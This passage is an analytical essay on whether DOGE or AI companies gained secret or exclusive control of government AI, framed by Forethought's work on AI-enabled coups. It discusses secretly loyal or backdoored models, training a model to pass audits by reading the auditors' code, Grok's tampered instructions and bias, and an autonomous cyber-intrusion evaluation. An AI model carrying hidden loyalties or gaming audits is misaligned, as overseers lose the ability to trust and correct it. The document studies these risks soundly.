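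Defenders of DOGE can argue that voters elected Trump to run the executive branch and that shrinking it is a legitimate policy. Under the unitary executive theory, an official who obstructs lawful instructions is defying the voters' choice. Schneier and Sanders grant that AI could in principle help new leaders carry out voters' wishes quickly. The Biden administration had also disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development. The defence is strong for the hiring freeze and voluntary resignations, but weaker where someone used power that belonged to another office. Besides McMahon's finding against DOGE, a California court held in September 2025 that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to dismiss their probationary staff. The government has appealed.

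### Can dismissals alone make subordinates loyal?

Dismissals can make a workforce more compliant. People who object strongly to a leader's plans may be the most likely to accept an offer to leave, and those who stay have watched colleagues lose their jobs. One EPA manager reportedly warned staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Such a warning can silence people whether or not any AI is reading their messages. The administration also fired independent inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside agencies, and did not need AI to remove that check.

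Compliance of this kind falls short of the full loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear, because the remaining employees can still refuse an order or talk to a reporter. The cuts also reduced the government's capacity. The Internal Revenue Service alone lost almost a quarter of its workforce. Where the administration wanted more capacity, it recruited people. Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection both grew during Trump's first year back in office, and their parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, hired about 25,000 employees.

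## Did DOGE or technology companies gain secret or exclusive control of AI in government?

DOGE gained very wide access to government data in 2025, but there is no public evidence that it controlled AI stronger than what others could buy, or that it put secretly loyal AI into an agency. The answer is less clear for the technology companies, because by late 2026 the leading ones had stronger models than they sold, and one had fought the Pentagon over who could set limits on how its models were used.

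### What data DOGE could reach

Trump's founding order told agency heads to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems. How much access followed is still unclear. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), an audit published that September, covered six agencies. Four (the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education, the weather and oceans agency NOAA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission) reported that their DOGE teams could use more than 23 systems for contracts, grants, staffing and finance. They did not give the auditors enough information to establish the extent of that access. The other two, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, did not respond when asked which systems DOGE could use.

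At the Treasury, the DOGE team had broad access to three payment systems between 20 January and 11 April 2025. GAO found that the bureau running them had not fully implemented its security and privacy controls, and that one team member had failed to secure information properly. By September 2026 the bureau had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations.

The auditors found no evidence that, between 16 April and 25 July 2025, DOGE staff had entered human resources systems at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. Daniel Berulis, who worked in the board's IT department, had alleged that a large amount of data left the board's network in early March, after DOGE staff arrived. The board denied giving DOGE access, and the audit doesn't settle that dispute because the period it covered began after the alleged events.

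The most serious allegations concern the Social Security Administration. In 2025 its chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE members had put a copy of the Numident, the agency's master file of Social Security numbers, on a cloud server that lacked mandatory security monitoring. An internal assessment had warned of "catastrophic impact" if anyone compromised the data, according to American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*. A second complaint, made public in March 2026, alleged that a former DOGE engineer had told colleagues he put the Numident and the agency's death records on a thumb drive to use at his new private employer. He reportedly expected a presidential pardon if this proved illegal.

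In a January 2026 court filing, the Justice Department admitted that DOGE members had shared agency data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, and that the agency could not tell exactly what was on it. American Oversight, which is suing for the records, says the filing "seemingly confirmed" Borges's account, though the lapse it described was somewhat different. The department also disclosed that one DOGE member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to examine state voter rolls and overturn election results. It said it had seen no evidence that Social Security data reached the group.

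DOGE gained access to the Social Security Administration but lacked competence. Hager (2025), in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*, drew on dozens of insiders and 15 hours of interviews with Leland Dudek, the agency's former acting chief. Dudek described the team as "a bunch of people who didn't know what they were doing". The team searched for the fraud that Musk and Trump had claimed was there, while neglecting long waits for disability decisions. Some of its members stayed on in permanent jobs, including the agency's top technology posts, so their influence outlasted Musk's departure.

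### What the courts decided

Judges at first restricted DOGE's access to several government systems. In February 2025, two federal judges in New York, Paul Engelmayer and then Jeannette Vargas, limited its access to Treasury payment records, though Vargas later restored access for staff who had completed training. In Maryland, Judge Ellen Hollander blocked most of its access to Social Security records and called its search for fraud a "fishing expedition".

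Higher courts were more sympathetic to DOGE. On 6 June the Supreme Court let it use the Social Security records while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. In August a divided appeals court lifted a similar order restricting DOGE's access to records at the Treasury, the Department of Education and the Office of Personnel Management. Both rulings concerned access during litigation and left open much of the argument about whether DOGE had acted lawfully.

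The administration was also linking government databases. A March 2025 order from Trump told agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data. The Department of Homeland Security linked Social Security records to SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, so that states could check the citizenship of many voters at once. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Judge Dabney Friedrich let that agreement stand in May 2025, but in November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the IRS had broken the law when it gave out about 47,000 addresses in response to a request for 1.28 million.

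### Why exclusive data is not exclusive AI

In Forethought's framework, exclusive access means having far stronger AI than everyone else. DOGE's staff held records that no rival could see, but having unique data is not the same as having a better model. They analysed documents with commercial products, including an outdated OpenAI model at Veterans Affairs.

The data matters more for backsliding, because it adds to what a government can do with its existing legal powers. If an official needed five minutes to check each of the 1.28 million people in the immigration request, the work would take about 107,000 hours, or nearly 60 years for one full-time employee. Linked databases can match the records almost at once, and AI can then read the case files that ordinary software cannot. Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders will use this capacity to pursue opponents selectively. The voter-roll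 agreement comes closest to that purpose in the DOGE record, though nobody has shown that it led to any enforcement.

Even simple data entry can be coercive. In April 2025 the Social Security Administration listed more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead, which can cut people off from jobs, banks and benefits. *Whistleblower Alleges Social Security Records Targeted in Immigration Push* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that a former senior official has since alleged that the administration discussed doing the same to millions of living people to press immigrants to leave the country. Doing this requires control of a list that other institutions trust, but not advanced AI.

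### Musk, Grok and the test for secret loyalty

Musk owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, throughout his time in government. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people, that DOGE was using a customised version of Grok to analyse government data. Two of them said DOGE staff had encouraged Homeland Security officials to use it, although the department had not approved it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any particular tool, and Reuters could not establish what data had gone into the system.

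If the report was right, Musk's company stood to gain a customer and perhaps access to valuable data. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, so it matters whether Musk was personally involved, but no public evidence settles this. Officials knew who owned Grok, and even a purchase corrupted by Musk's conflict of interest would not show that Grok had a secret loyalty, which is a property of the AI itself.

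Grok's political behaviour is more relevant. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing the instructions. That July, users could see in Grok 4's displayed reasoning that it was searching for Musk's posts on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had searched for the company's and Musk's views because it had no opinion of its own, and that it had changed the instructions to stop this.

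The May episode involved a deliberate, unannounced change, so it comes closer to a secret loyalty than the July one does, but it was crude enough for the public to notice within hours. In August, Davidson said on AXRP that Musk was altering Grok's prompts to promote his own political views "in a totally shameless way", and took this as a sign that company leaders will use AI to extend their own influence. On that account the bias was open, and users could discount it or choose another model. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, within a week of Grok producing antisemitic posts that praised Hitler.

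Nobody has reported a confirmed secret loyalty in a government AI system. This is weak evidence that none exists, because outsiders rarely have the access needed to find one. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors examine a model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. No public evidence shows that agencies demanded all of this before buying. A company's own audits could also fail. Davidson told AXRP that staff who shape a model's behaviour could train it to pass an audit if they could read the auditors' code, so companies should keep the two teams' work separate.

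A better reason to doubt that such a system existed in 2025 is that the models were too erratic. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that April that testers who tried a very large number of inputs would probably notice a hidden agenda, and that undetected loyalties were not yet a real risk. His argument applies to the models DOGE used, but it weakens as models become more capable and consistent.

### Who supplies the government's AI

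No single company had exclusive control of federal AI in 2025. In June the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts with the same limit to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Over the next two months the General Services Administration announced deals with all four companies for civilian agencies.

| Product | Price per agency | Term |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year |
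| Anthropic's Claude | $1 | One year |
| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Through 2026 |
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 | 18 months |

The prices were introductory offers. OpenAI's $1 offer gave it no formal authority, but an agency that builds its work around one product may find it costly to switch once the offer ends. The companies were also selling versions of products that businesses could already buy, so officials gained convenience and security features rather than exclusive access to more capable AI.

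Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments build military AI using systems from several independent projects, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI cannot spread through an entire force. Having several suppliers fits this part of Forethought's advice, but four contracts do not guarantee the protection. Agencies could still give one supplier all the sensitive work, or never use one company's model to check another's.

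"AI-Enabled Coups" proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests or consolidate the power of ruling officials. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order regulates what a model may say, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example of the bias to avoid, but it does not stop officials from using a neutral model to search for political opponents.

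### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Contracts can impose such limits on officials, and Forethought recommends writing them into the terms of service because, it argues, a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. A dispute in early 2026 tested that argument. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use", and in February he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept.

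The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use and that existing law and policy already governed both. It objected to a private company having a veto. Elected governments answer to voters for military decisions, commanders cannot negotiate with a supplier during an operation, and a company that can withhold its software from a war also has considerable unaccountable power. Forethought's framework gives this argument weight because it includes company executives among the potential coup plotters.

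Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company also said its models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Its point about surveillance closely matches the worry about state capacity, because each purchase might be lawful, but combining the records gives the government a power that no legislature has debated.

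Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. It accepted lawful use in general but said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added wording on surveillance. Anthropic sued. In March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law.

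The dispute supports half of Forethought's reasoning. Hegseth could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but he could punish the company and turn to its competitors. Davidson anticipated this on AXRP when he said that several competing companies might be in a weak position if a president demanded AI without safeguards. Competition therefore protects against a disloyal supplier but also makes a principled one easier to replace. A law requiring every supplier to adopt the same limit would avoid this weakness, but Congress would have to pass it.

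### How much closer AI is to the threshold

In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that AI was far short of the abilities that would enable a coup. That is no longer true of every ability on their list. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the first model to beat the institute's much easier test network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April 2026.

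This matters because hacking military AI is one route to a coup that Forethought describes, though hacking a simulated company falls well short of hacking a defended army. Success at hacking is also weak evidence of skill at political strategy or running a government.

The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they release. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson told Gultasli that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from wide release because of its hacking ability. There are sound safety reasons for this. But Davidson argued that whether a company or a government imposes the restriction, perhaps only a few hundred or a few thousand people could end up controlling a very powerful technology. He believed the US government was the only government with direct access to Mythos. Britain's institute had tested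 the preview version, but testing a model is different from having it available for national use.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) finds that the best models anyone can download trail the best closed models by about half a year in cyber skills. Rivals therefore soon reach any given level of skill, which makes lasting exclusive control difficult. Half a year may still be long enough for one operation, and a company's unreleased models extend its lead further. The companies now meet part of the test for exclusive access, since a few people in each hold abilities that others lack. But several companies have these abilities at once, and outside testers have examined some of the models. DOGE does not meet the test at all, because its central organisation had faded by November 2025, before any of these models appeared.

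### Power without a coup

Musk's position fits an idea Davidson described to 80,000 Hours better than it fits either test. Davidson said three things strengthen one another: political power and legitimacy, economic power, and the intellectual work of superhuman AI. An alliance between politicians and an AI company could combine them. The AI would work out what might persuade each member of Congress, money would support their re-election, and the company could bring jobs to their districts.

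Musk and Trump had the first two ingredients. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election and then received a role in government. The third was missing, because Grok in 2025 could not do the work of a superhuman political staff. The alliance was also fragile. In June 2025 they quarrelled in public, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. He could make that threat because the state still had other suppliers and did not depend on Musk's AI to function.

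Davidson nevertheless connects DOGE to the future he fears. He told Gultasli that "early versions of this logic" were visible in DOGE, meaning the logic of replacing civil servants with AI that simply obeys. His point was that a government that values low cost and speed above all will want to replace officials once AI can do their jobs, whether or not anyone intends a coup.

Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, goes further in separating concentrated power from coups. In *Extreme power concentration*, she describes the danger as a handful of people coming to make all the important decisions about the future. They could do this by seizing a government. They could also gain power economically, through extreme wealth or because governments that rely on taxes from AI companies need their citizens less. The third route is "epistemic interference", the erosion of people's ability to understand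 what is happening and act together in their own interests. Each route makes the others easier, since wealth buys political influence and control of information hides how that influence is used.

In Hadshar's fictional scenario, a company called Apex supplies the AI that advises a government council. The AI steers the council through thousands of small recommendations, and by 2035 the company's executives could seize control but don't need to. Nobody obviously breaks the law, so a search for a coup would find nothing.

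Little in the DOGE record shows these forces at full strength. Hadshar notes that no company yet earns even 1% of the world's income. Musk owned both an AI model, Grok, and a major social network, X, which gave him unusual influence over information, but people could see Grok's bias and had plenty of other sources. The public knew little about DOGE because agencies followed the older practice of withholding records, both from auditors and from the groups that sued for them.

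Hadshar also thinks that commercial competition and better tools for understanding events could spread power more widely. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI. Anthropic's one-dollar offer had partly done this by including Congress and the courts, but it covered only the models Anthropic sold, not the stronger ones it kept for itself.
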